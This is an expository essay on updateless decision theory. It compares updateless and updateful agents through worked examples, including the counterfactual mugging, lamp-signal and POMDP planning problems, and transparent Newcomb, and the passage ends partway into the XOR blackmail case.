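# Updateless Decision Theory and Learning from Evidence

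## What is an updateless agent, and what would it mean for one to learn?

Updateless decision theory, or UDT, is a family of theories of rational choice that Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai began in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion website. On most accounts of rational choice, an agent revises its beliefs based on what it observes, then does whatever looks best according to the revised beliefs. An updateless agent instead works out which overall plan was best according to the beliefs it started with, then does what that plan prescribes for its current situation. The two kinds of agent usually behave alike, but in a few problems they act differently, and the updateless agent can seem to ignore something it knows.

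### Beliefs, plans and expected utility

A commuter decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Before she looks outside, she gives rain a probability of 40%. This is her prior, the probability she assigns before seeing the evidence. She also knows that the sky is dark at breakfast on 75% of days when it later rains and 25% of days when it stays dry.

This morning the sky is dark. Her prior probability was 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for a dark sky followed by rain, and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for a dark sky followed by dry weather. Rain accounts for two-thirds of the total, so her posterior, the probability of rain she assigns after taking the observation into account, is 2/3. She reached it by conditionalization, the Bayesian rule that after learning E, her new probability of X is her old probability of X given E. If the sky had been clear, the same rule would have given her 0.10/0.55, or about 18%.

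To choose an act, she also needs utilities, which are numbers that measure how good or bad each outcome is for her. Suppose carrying the umbrella has a utility of −3, getting soaked has a utility of −10, and staying dry without the umbrella has a utility of 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard view that decision theory recommends an option whose utility is at least as high as that of every other option. Under the dark sky, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of about −6.7 and taking it has −3, so she takes it. Under a clear sky, she would leave it at home because going without it has an expected utility of −1.8, which is higher than −3.

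An observation history is the sequence of everything an agent has observed up to a given moment. The commuter's history has one item, the sky, and hearing a radio forecast would add another. A policy is a function that assigns an act to every possible observation history. With two possible skies and two acts, she has four policies, and she can calculate the expected utility of each before she looks outside. Under her prior, taking the umbrella only if the sky is dark has an expected utility of −2.35, always taking it −3, never taking it −4, and taking it only if the sky is clear −4.65.

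### The two agents as formulas

Write o for the observation history, a for an act, π for a policy and U for utility, and let E be the expectation under the prior. An updateful agent conditionalizes on its observations and then picks the best act:

a\*(o) = the act a that maximizes E[U | o, a]

An updateless agent picks the best policy and then looks up its own situation in it:

π\* = the policy π that maximizes E[U | π], and the act is π\*(o)

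Both formulas contain o, but the agents use it differently. The updateful agent uses o to reweight the possible outcomes before comparing acts. The updateless agent ranks policies without reference to o, and uses o only to look up the act that the highest-ranked policy assigns to it. An agent's standpoint of evaluation is the probability distribution by which it weighs outcomes when it chooses. For an updateful agent this is the posterior, which changes with every observation, while an updateless agent always uses the prior.

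The commuter takes her umbrella when the sky is dark whichever formula she uses, and Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* states that the two formulas generally agree on normal problems.

The distinction between updateful and updateless agents is separate from the older dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists. Causal decision theorists hold that an act's expected utility should reflect what the act would cause. Evidential decision theorists treat the act as evidence about the world, whether or not it causes anything. Both evaluate acts after taking observations into account, so both are updateful. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, UDT treats consequences as evidential decision theory does, but differs from both theories by not conditioning on the observation.

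### The counterfactual mugging

The standard case in which the two agents choose differently comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009). Omega, a stock figure in such puzzles, reliably predicts other people's choices and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega now appears, explains all this, and reports that the coin came up tails. Should the agent pay?

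An updateful agent conditionalizes on tails. Heads drops to probability zero, and with it the $10,000. What remains is a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, and the agent refuses. An updateless agent compares policies under the prior, where heads still has probability one half. The policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth $0. So the agent pays, although it knows that the coin fell tails and that the money is gone for good.

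A branch is a possible course of events, identified by what the agent observes in it. The mugging has a tails branch and a heads branch. Omega predicts what the agent would do in the tails branch, and that prediction determines what the agent receives in the heads branch. This kind of influence is a cross-branch effect. The commuter's mornings have no such effects, because what happens to her on dark mornings doesn't depend on a prediction of what she would do under a clear sky.

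Nesov took care to block the easy ways out. An agent that knew of the game in advance could bind itself, for example by a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused, but this agent hears of the game only after the toss. Omega will never come back, so paying earns no reputation and no later reward. A postscript even rules out the consolation that the coin fell heads in some parallel world. Nesov then left it as a question whether giving up the $100 was "an example of winning". (The idea had a forerunner: a comment under his post credits much the same case to Joshua Von Korff, whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described in 2007.)

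One of his readers argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays should pay when the time comes. Another objected that the calculation uses equal chances that no longer apply, because the coin has landed and paying now does nothing to get the $10,000. Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about which probabilities to use.

The updateful agent refuses to pay, but if it had been offered a binding commitment early enough, it would have committed to paying for the sake of the $4,950 expected gain. The wiki entry calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that in some cases the agent would strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it makes in the moment. The entry treats this as the fundamental problem that UDT was meant to solve. An updateless agent doesn't need a binding commitment, because it already acts as though it had made every commitment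 it would have wanted to make.

### From single acts to whole policies

In August, after Nesov had posed his puzzle, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a general procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai takes the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. The world is a program that calls S as a subroutine. S may be uncertain which program its world is, so it has preferences over a list of programs. For each candidate Y, S estimates how all these programs would run if it returned Y on input X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from a "mathematical intuition" module. Dai assumed this module because how to handle uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts was an open problem.

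The procedure has no Bayesian updating step. When the algorithm receives X, it does not set the probability of any program to zero and rescale the rest. It may leave out programs that never call it with X, but only if what those programs do is also logically independent of what it returns. In the mugging, the heads program never calls S with the input "tails", but it does run Omega's predictor, and the predictor's result depends on what S would return for "tails". The heads program therefore stays in the calculation, and the agent pays. (Dai's own code swaps heads and tails.) The predictor need not be perfect. At Nesov's stakes, paying has the higher expected value if it raises the chance of a "pays" prediction by more than one percentage point, since 1% of $10,000 is $100.

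The post did not use the name "updateless decision theory", but Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* lists it as the first description of what later became known as UDT1. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that "updateless" refers to the expectation in the formula, which an agent takes under its prior and not under an updated distribution. *Understanding Trust* credits Dai with the theory, while Arbital lists Dai and Nesov as co-inventors.

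One weakness of UDT1 is that it chooses an output only for the input it has received. The wiki entry gives an example in which an experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to take $20 whatever the coin shows. But a UDT1 agent that sees heads considers only its answer to heads. If it assigns probability q to its counterpart taking $10, and its own choice does not change that estimate, then choosing $10 is worth 10q dollars in expectation and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − q). It therefore takes $10 whenever q is above two-thirds. The agent reasons from its prior throughout, but it fails to coordinate its choice for heads with its choice for tails.

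Dai published a fix, UDT1.1, in February 2010. The agent chooses the entire mapping from inputs to outputs at once. The example has four possible mappings, worth $20, $10, $0 and $0, so the agent chooses the one worth $20. In *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, Tyrrell McAllister compares the two versions. UDT1 computes an expected utility for each output, given the input it has received, whereas UDT1.1 computes one for each mapping without using any input, then applies the best mapping to whatever input arrives. The formula for π\* above is the UDT1.1 rule.

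### Three senses of "learning"

The mugged agent hands over $100 because of how the coin could have landed, even though it has seen the coin land the other way. It may therefore seem not to have learned how the coin landed. Whether it has depends on what "learned" means, and the word has at least three senses.

In the weakest sense, an agent learns if its actions depend on what it observes. An updateless agent can do this because a policy is a function of the observation history. Demski and colleagues count even the agent's memory as part of the observation, so a policy can depend on a lifetime of experience. Dai illustrated the point with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score depends on how much probability it gave to the colour that appears. The best policy over all possible orders of drawing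 is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red, 3/8 after two. The agent appears to keep track of the urn's contents, but it never has to conditionalize on a draw.

Learning can also mean revising one's probabilities, as the commuter did when she went from 40% to two-thirds. It is less clear whether an updateless agent learns in this sense. Its formula contains no posterior, yet the mugged agent pays because it is in the tails history and would act differently in the heads history, so it is not confused about which history it is in. Its behavior in the mugging fits either of two descriptions, that it has no current beliefs beyond its prior or that it has ordinary current beliefs that play no part in its choice.

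In the most demanding sense, learning means re-evaluation, in which the agent judges its plans afresh by its revised probabilities and drops a plan that no longer looks good. An updateless agent by definition does not do this, and that affects more than its response to a coin toss. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to exactly those agents that would refuse Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. The policy of paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and the policy of refusing 10,000p, so refusing is better once p exceeds about 0.33. An updateless agent with such a prior turns Omega down even when it is standing in front of Omega and is certain that No-mega is not there. When such an agent chooses a plan, it gives a possibility no less weight after learning that the possibility is not actual.

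An updateless agent responds to evidence, but there is dispute over whether it also revises its beliefs and whether it should let revised beliefs govern its plans. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Abram Demski (2024) argues that a realistic agent has to find out which decision problem it faces, and that UDT "doesn't learn like this by default". He imagines a critic replying that an updateless agent departs from what would be best in its own branch of the tree of possibilities only when it has a good reason to. Demski answers that a reason drawn from the prior is no more reliable than the prior.

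## Why does a plan fixed in advance behave like learning?

In most decision problems, an updateful agent, which plans using its revised beliefs, does the same thing as an updateless agent. These problems are separable, meaning that the agent's policy does not influence what it observes, and the payoff in each branch depends only on the act the agent takes there. In a separable problem, the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior prescribes, for every observation, an act with the highest expected utility under the posterior. Statisticians have relied on this result since the middle of the twentieth century, often updating their beliefs as a shortcut to finding the best plan.

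### A signal about two worlds

Suppose an agent is in one of two worlds, A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. It cannot see which, but it can see a lamp that is either red or green. The lamp is red with probability 0.8 in world A and 0.3 in world B. The agent then chooses between act a, which yields 10 in world A, and act b, which yields 12 in world B. Each act yields nothing in the other world.

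An updateful agent sees the lamp's color before choosing an act. The prior probability of being in A and seeing red is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and that of being in B and seeing red is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The total probability of red is therefore 0.60, and the posterior probability of A after red is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. The expected utility is then 8 for act a and 2.4 for act b, so the agent takes a. After green, the posterior probability of A is 0.12/0.40 = 0.3. The expected utility is then 3 for act a and 8.4 for act b, so the agent takes b.

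An updateless agent compares its four policies before the lamp lights up. The value of each policy is the sum of its contributions in the red and green branches, both weighted by the prior.

| Policy | Red branch | Green branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a on red, a on green | 4.80 | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| b on red, b on green | 1.44 | 3.36 | 4.80 |
| a on red, b on green | 4.80 | 3.36 | 8.16 |
| b on red, a on green | 1.44 | 1.20 | 2.64 |

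The best policy is to take a on red and b on green, exactly as the updateful agent does.

The updateless agent never calculates a posterior, but its arithmetic is nearly the same as the updateful agent's. In the red branch, it compares 0.48 × 10 = 4.8 for a with 0.12 × 12 = 1.44 for b. The updateful agent conditions on red, which only divides both numbers by 0.60, the probability of red, giving 8 and 2.4. Dividing both by the same positive number cannot change which is larger, so both agents choose a.

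### The proof

The general argument has the same structure as the table. For any policy π, the expected utility under the prior is an average over the possible observations:

E[U | π] = Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o | π) × E[U | o, π]

This holds in every problem, separable or not. In a separable problem, two simplifications are available. The policy does not influence what the agent observes, so P(o | π) is just P(o). The payoff after o depends only on the act taken there, so the agent can replace the whole policy in the last term with the single act π(o):

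E[U | π] = Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o) × E[U | o, π(o)]

Each term of the sum now contains only one of the policy's prescriptions. A policy may pair any act with any observation, so the agent can change what it would do on red without changing what it would do on green. It can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. For a given o, P(o) is a fixed weight, so the agent needs the act a that maximizes E[U | o, a]. This is the updateful agent's problem, so π\*(o) = a\*(o).

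The updateless and updateful agents can differ in two minor cases. If two acts tie for best after some observation, the agents might choose different ones, although neither loses anything by it. If an observation has a prior probability of zero, its term in the expected utility calculation is zero whatever the policy prescribes, so the updateless agent is indifferent about how to respond to it. The updateful agent has no posterior in this case, because conditionalization would require dividing by zero.

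The result also has a compact form. Let x be what the agent observes, y the act it takes, and f(x, y) the expected utility of y given x. Let g be any function that assigns an act to each x. Then

max<sub>y</sub> E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max<sub>y</sub> f(x, y)] = max<sub>g</sub> E[f(x, g(x))]

The left expression is the value of the best single act, chosen without seeing x. The middle one is the value of seeing x and then picking the best act. The right one is the value of the best function, chosen in advance. For the lamp, these are 6, 8.16 and 8.16. The last two are equal because f(x, g(x)) never exceeds the maximum of f over acts for that x, and the function that picks a maximizing act for every x reaches that maximum every time. The equality requires x to have the same probabilities whichever g the agent adopts, and it can fail when a predictor's response to g affects what happens.

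Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, describes the same relation between a "basic" decision problem and a "derived" one, in which a person states in advance which act he will choose for each possible observation. His example is a shopper deciding whether to buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes. The grapes may be poor, fair or excellent, with prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. On this information, the best act is to buy one pound, which has an expected utility of 1.

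Suppose the grocer first lets the shopper taste a few grapes, and the tasting has five possible outcomes, from discouraging to encouraging. With four acts and five outcomes, the shopper has 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 policies. He can find the best one by choosing the best of the four acts for each outcome, without considering the other outcomes. The best acts are to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 pounds, respectively, and this policy is worth 161/128, or about 1.26. Two acts are nearly tied for the fourth outcome, where buying two pounds has an expected utility of 44/27 and buying one has 43/27, but he still doesn't need to consider the other four outcomes to choose between them.

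Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, gives a version for continuous data, with losses in place of utilities and an integral in place of the sum. In statistics, a Bayes rule is a decision rule with the lowest expected loss under the prior. Evans proves that if a rule minimizes expected loss under the posterior for every possible set of data, it is a Bayes rule. He presents this result as useful for finding Bayes rules, so the posterior here helps solve a problem stated in terms of the prior.

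One of his examples shows how much learning can fit into a fixed formula. A statistician wants to estimate an unknown mean from n measurements, each with variance σ². Her prior for the mean is a normal distribution centred on 0 with variance τ², and her loss is the square of her error. If x̄ is the average of the measurements, her best rule is

estimate = x̄ × nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

She can write this formula down before she measures anything. If the two variances are equal, her estimate is half the measurement when she has one, 90% of the average when she has nine, and 99% when she has 99. The more data she collects, the less her estimate depends on her prior, although she never revises the formula.

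### Several steps and a costly experiment

Suppose the agent must now pay 1 to light the lamp, which has been free so far, but may also act without looking. Paying and then following the signal is worth 8.16 − 1 = 7.16, while taking act a without looking is worth 6. The best policy under the prior therefore begins with an experiment. The agent would pay any price below 8.16 − 6 = 2.16.

Savage treats the cost of observation in the same way, by subtracting its expected value from the value of the best derived act. His shopper would pay up to 0.26 for a taste of the grapes. A free observation cannot make the best plan worse, because the agent can ignore it. Savage considers an apparent exception in which a sick person could live with some cheer while uncertain, but would be in agony if he knew that death was imminent. He suggests that the information only seems free and that the distress is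 its cost, though he grants that this interpretation may seem forced.

A policy can also specify when to stop investigating. Suppose the price of lighting the lamp falls to 0.05 and the agent can light it at most twice, with the two colours independent of each other within each world. Act b is better than act a whenever the probability of A is below 6/11, or about 0.545. After a green signal the probability is 0.3, and a second signal would move it to either 0.11 or 0.53. The agent would take b in either case, so a second signal isn't worth paying for. After a red signal the probability is 0.8, and a green second signal would lower it to 0.53, so the agent would switch from a to b. The chance of this switch makes the second signal worth 0.08, which is more than its price.

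The best policy is therefore to look once, look again only if the first signal is red, and take *a* only after two reds. After costs, it is worth 8.128, compared with 8.11 for always looking exactly once, 8.108 for always looking twice, and 6 for never looking. An agent that fixed this policy at the outset would still seem to an onlooker to be deciding as it went along whether it knew enough to act.

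The proof needs a small adjustment to cover such cases, because paying for the lamp does influence what the agent observes. In a problem with several steps, an act may affect later observations and payoffs in the branches that follow it. The condition is that prescriptions for histories that do not occur have no effect on what happens in the history that does. Under this condition, the agent can solve the problem from the end backwards. Let h be a history, including the agent's own past acts, and let V(h) be the expected utility of continuing from h in the best way. Then

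V(h) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

The one-step proof applies directly to the last decision, so the best prescription there is the act with the highest expected utility given the history. Once the agent has worked out the best last act for every history, it can treat the value of reaching each of those histories as a known payoff. The second-to-last decision then becomes a one-step problem, and the same argument applies to each earlier decision, back to the first. A policy that is best under the prior is therefore also best from every later history it reaches with positive probability, judged by the posterior at that history.

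*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an agent facing two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. At even odds, opening either door has an expected value of −45. After the agent hears the tiger once, the probability that the tiger is on that side is 0.85, and opening the other door has an expected value of −6.5. After it hears the tiger twice on the same side, the probability rises to about 0.97 and the expected value to about 6.7.

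In the long-run version that Kaelbling and colleagues solve, the tiger moves to a random door each time the agent opens one, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the lead it needs rises to five. They stress that their framework makes no distinction between acts that change the world and acts that gather information, since in general every act does both. The agent listens because the policy with the highest expected reward includes listening, so it doesn't need a separate motive of curiosity to run experiments.

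### Why the posterior can stand in for the history

A policy has to cover a great many observation histories, but for most purposes the agent can ignore nearly all the differences between them. If the agent's utility depends on the world w and the act a, then after history h the expected utility of a is

E[U | h, a] = Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w | h) × U(w, a)

The history affects expected utility only through the posterior, P(w | h), so two histories that lead to the same posterior give every act the same expected utility. In the lamp example, red then green and green then red both give A a probability of 8/15, or about 0.53. If the agent could see either history, the same act is best after both, and a policy can treat them alike without lowering its expected utility.

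The same is true when the agent has further observations to make, as long as the chance of each next observation depends only on the current state of the world and the act. The posterior then also fixes the probability of everything the agent might see next. This assumption is usual in partially observable Markov decision processes, the problems that Kaelbling and colleagues study. In these problems, the state of the world changes partly at random and partly in response to the agent's acts, and the agent observes it only imperfectly. The agent's belief state is its current probability distribution over the possible states. Given the belief state, further detail about past acts and observations would not add to the agent's knowledge of the current state or help it earn more reward.

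The agent can calculate a new belief state from the old one, its last act and its latest observation, without storing the rest of its history. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares, where the third square is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, so they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot now has a fairly good idea of where it is, even though all the squares it has seen look the same.

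There are two ways to build an agent that acts on this basis. An updateful agent has one component that keeps its belief state up to date and another that turns belief states into acts. An updateless agent has a policy tree, which lists a first act, then an act for each possible observation, then further acts for the observations after those. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent with the best tree for its starting belief state can follow that tree from one observation to the next without updating its beliefs. In these problems, the two designs earn the same expected reward.

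The textbook chapter *Exact Belief State Planning* (2022) gives the formulas for both designs. It evaluates a tree by calculating the tree's expected utility from each possible starting state and averaging the results, weighted by the starting beliefs. That average is the updateless agent's E[U | π]. The chapter also describes an agent that looks one step ahead, updates its beliefs for each observation it might receive, and takes the act with the best expected result. The advantage of updating is that it takes less computation, since the number of possible trees grows explosively. With two acts and two observations at each step, there are 2<sup>1,023</sup> ten-step plans.

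Sometimes an agent needs neither the tree nor the belief state. In the tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues reduce the best policy to a small diagram of linked nodes. The agent remembers which node it is at, takes the act written there, and follows the link that matches what it hears. Each node corresponds to how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. The agent stores no probabilities, but it acts exactly as a careful Bayesian would because the designers used the probabilities to draw the diagram.

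Savage's chapter on the value of observations helps explain how far such compression can go. A statistic is a summary of the data, and it is sufficient if someone who knows it gains nothing by also knowing the full data. For a series of independent yes-or-no observations with the same unknown chance of "yes", the number of yeses is sufficient, so an experimenter can record that number instead of the whole list. Savage shows that the posterior is always sufficient, and that every sufficient statistic determines the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. If an agent's policy is to be the best possible for every set of payoffs, the agent must therefore be able to recover the likelihood ratio from what it remembers. In this sense, a good enough plan has to contain the information that Bayesian updating would extract, even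 if the agent following it never updates.

### Normal form and extensive form

Statisticians and decision theorists call the agreement between the two agents the equivalence of normal-form and extensive-form analysis. In normal-form analysis, a person lists every complete plan and chooses one at the start. In extensive-form analysis, the person makes each decision only on reaching it, usually after working backwards from the last decisions to the first.

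*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) uses the example of a walker who is going to the Lake District tomorrow. With a waterproof, the walk has a utility of 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather. Without one, it has a utility of 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. The walker can buy a newspaper today to read the forecast, which lowers the utility of every outcome by 1. There are six complete plans: two without the newspaper, and four with it, because the walker can decide about the waterproof separately for each of the two forecasts.

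Huntley and Troffaes give no probabilities for the example. Suppose that rain has a probability of one half and that the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not rain is coming. In the normal form, the walker calculates the value of all six plans. Both plans without the newspaper are worth 12.5, and the best plan, buying the newspaper and following the forecast, is worth 13. In the extensive form, the walker starts from the end. If the forecast is rain, taking the waterproof is worth 10 and leaving it 7. If the forecast is dry weather, taking it is worth 13 and leaving it 16. The two forecasts are equally likely, so buying the newspaper is worth (10 + 16)/2 = 13, and the walker arrives at the same plan and value as in the normal form.

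Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces this way of thinking about experiments to a question that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. The question led Abraham Wald to invent sequential analysis, a method for statistical decisions that is closely related to dynamic programming, which solves a problem in stages from the end. Wald and Wolfowitz's *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1950) then gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a sequential rule to be the best under a prior, along with recursion formulas that such rules obey. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, first published in the 1960s) opens its general theory with the "two basic modes of analysis", and Huntley and Troffaes cite it for the equivalence of the two forms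 under expected utility.

The equivalence depends on using expected utility. Evans describes another common approach to statistical decisions, minimax, which uses no prior and selects the rule whose worst case is least bad. In the lamp example, a minimax planner works out each policy's average payoff in each world and scores the policy by the lower of the two. Following the signal averages 8 in world A and 8.4 in world B, so it scores 8. The reverse policy scores 2, and the two policies that ignore the lamp score 0, so the planner chooses to follow the signal. But if the same person applies the worst-case test to the two acts only after the lamp shows red, the result changes. Each act pays nothing in one of the worlds, so both score 0, and the person has no reason to prefer act a. Expected utility is an average, so the sum in the proof splits into a separate term for each observation, but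 a minimum over worlds does not split this way.

Huntley and Troffaes ask which rules of choice keep the two forms in agreement, including rules that use neither probabilities nor utilities. They call a solution "subtree perfect" if it prescribes the same thing for any later part of a problem as it would if that part were the whole problem. They prove that this property is equivalent to agreement between the two forms, and they identify three conditions a rule must meet to have it. They assume act-state independence, which means that the person's decision has no bearing on which state of the world obtains. They set aside what happens when this assumption fails, as it does in the counterfactual mugging because of the predictor.

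### Learning as one's past self would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written extensively on decision theory, replied to a critic who had described updateless agents as scared of information. He argued that for an updateless agent, learning means responding to new information in the way its past self would have wanted for that branch. Such an agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything unless another agent is specifically punishing it for having learned.

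In separable problems, the agreement result fully supports the first claim with respect to behaviour. The act the past self would have wanted after a red signal is also the act that looks best to someone who has updated on red. The updateless agent responds to evidence, gathers more when that is worthwhile, and stops when it has enough. An observer who saw only its acts could not tell that it was evaluating them from its prior.

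The result doesn't settle whether the agent has revised its beliefs, because the policy tree and the belief tracker produce the same acts. Nor does it guarantee that the agent's prior was good. Suppose the prior gives world A a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.6. One green signal lowers this only to 0.84, so the best policy for a single signal is to take act a whatever the lamp shows. If the agent sees several signals before it acts, its best policy switches to b after three greens in a row. An updateful agent with the same prior changes its act at the same point. If the prior gave world B a probability of zero, neither agent would ever take b. In separable problems, then, a bad prior harms an agent that never updates no more than it harms one that does.

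Yudkowsky's second claim, that the agent never needs to stay ignorant, requires a weaker assumption than full separability. An agent that receives an observation can still adopt a policy of doing the same act whatever it sees. If this policy is worth as much as the same act without the observation, the best policy with the observation is worth at least as much as the best policy without it. The argument fails if observing itself makes things worse, as it does for Savage's patient and for an agent punished for knowing.

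He also accepts that an updateless agent will sometimes forgo the act that is best in its own branch, but he denies that choosing the best act for one's own branch was ever the principle of rational choice. The agreement result does not support either side, because both principles recommend the same acts in separable problems. The critic agreed that an updateless agent can let its future acts depend on what it learns. He was concerned about situations where other agents can exploit that dependence, so that an agent has to weigh the benefit of responding to information against the risk of being predictable.

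## When do the best plan and the best act after updating come apart?

The proof that updateless and updateful agents act alike requires three assumptions. The first two define a separable problem: the payoff in each branch depends only on the act taken there, and the policy influences observations only through acts already taken. The third is that each observation occurs at only one decision, so the agent never unknowingly faces the same choice twice. The lamp, grapes and tiger examples meet all three. When a problem violates one, the best policy under the prior can prescribe an act that looks like a mistake under the posterior.

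The counterexamples to the first two assumptions involve a predictor. An ordinary act has causal effects, meaning that it changes what happens afterwards. A predictor gives the agent's behavior two further kinds of effect. A retroactive effect occurs when the predictor foresees what the agent will do and acts on the forecast beforehand, so that the agent's past depends on what it does now. A cross-branch effect occurs when the prediction concerns a situation that does not arise, as in the counterfactual mugging. In both cases, the prediction matches the behavior because the predictor has a good model of how the agent decides, not because any cause runs backwards in time.

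Agents that update and then follow causal or evidential decision theory ("causal agents" and "evidential agents") both consider causal effects. Both ignore cross-branch effects, because after updating they give the other branches a probability of zero. A causal agent also ignores retroactive effects, while an evidential agent treats its act as evidence about what the predictor did, but only while it is still uncertain about that.

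### Payoffs that depend on other branches

The counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for $100 on tails and rewards would-be payers with $10,000 on heads, breaks only the first assumption. The coin is fair whatever the agent's policy, so the policy does not influence what the agent observes. But the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails:

E[U | π] = 0.5 × E[U | heads, π(tails)] + 0.5 × E[U | tails, π(tails)]

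In the lamp problem, each term of the sum contained a different prescription, but here π(tails) appears in both terms. Refusing maximizes the tails term and paying maximizes the heads term, so the agent has to choose one prescription for both. Paying gives the larger sum.

Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay, because after updating on tails they no longer count the payoff from heads. An evidential agent can regard its payment as evidence that Omega predicted it would pay, but that prediction earns the agent nothing on tails.

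An updateful theorist might complain that the mugging is unfair, because an agent on heads misses out on its reward because of something it never had the chance to do. According to Arbital, the payoff in a fair test of an updateless theory may depend on how the agent would behave given any input at all, while in a fair test of an updateful theory it may depend only on how the agent behaves given the inputs it actually gets.

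### Observations that depend on the policy

The second assumption fails in a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either a large closed box alone or both that box and a small one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if she expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty.

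In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the large box full. She is right 99% of the time. The agent sees that the large box is full. Should it take only the large box or both?

Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the large box is worth $1,000,000, so causal and evidential agents both take the two boxes. If the large box had been closed, the evidential agent would have taken only that box, because leaving the $1,000 would have been good evidence that the large box was full. When the agent can already see the money, leaving the $1,000 provides no further evidence about what the large box contains.

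An updateless agent compares policies. If the large box is empty, it should take the $1,000 in any case, since the predictor doesn't consider what it would do then. That leaves two policies worth comparing:

- Take only the large box if it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both boxes if the large one is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The updateless agent leaves the $1,000 behind. This policy costs it $1,000 when the box is full, but raises the probability that the box is full from 1% to 99%. An updateful agent ignores this difference because it has already conditioned on the box being full. At these stakes, leaving the $1,000 is the better policy if the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

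Yudkowsky and Soares defend taking only the million-dollar box even when the agent can see that it is full, though it may seem absurd to give up money to fill a box that is already full. They argue that the predictor examined the same reasoning the agent is now doing. If this reasoning ends in taking both boxes, it probably ended that way in the predictor's model too, and the agent would probably be looking at an empty box. About 99 of every hundred agents disposed to take both boxes find the million-dollar box empty.

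Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the problem has the same structure as one of Derek Parfit's, about which many people have the opposite intuition. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can predict with 99% accuracy whether he will, and he values his life at $1,000,000. Once he is safe in the city, both causal and evidential agents see nothing to gain by paying. Under the prior, a policy of paying has an expected value of −$10,990 and a policy of not paying −$990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as between the two policies for the boxes. They suggest that people judge the cases differently because a death in the desert is vivid and because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. Anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes needs to name a relevant difference between the cases,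 though the match does not prove that leaving the $1,000 box is right.

The transparent boxes also show how updating can make information harmful. With a closed box, an evidential agent expects $990,000. If it can see inside, it expects $11,000, so it would pay for a blindfold, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe. A causal agent takes both boxes and expects $11,000 whether or not it can see inside.

### A letter about termites

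The updateless agent tries to make its own branch more likely in transparent Newcomb, but less likely in a case called XOR blackmail. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe a homeowner who hears a rumor that her house has termites. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it does, then sends her a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true: that she has termites, or that she will pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains all this. Now that it has arrived, should she pay?

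Suppose the probability of termites is 1%, the damage would cost $10,000, and the sender demands $100. (Soares and Levinstein use larger sums.) If she is someone who pays, she gets the letter only when the house has no termites, whereas someone who refuses gets it only when the house is infested.

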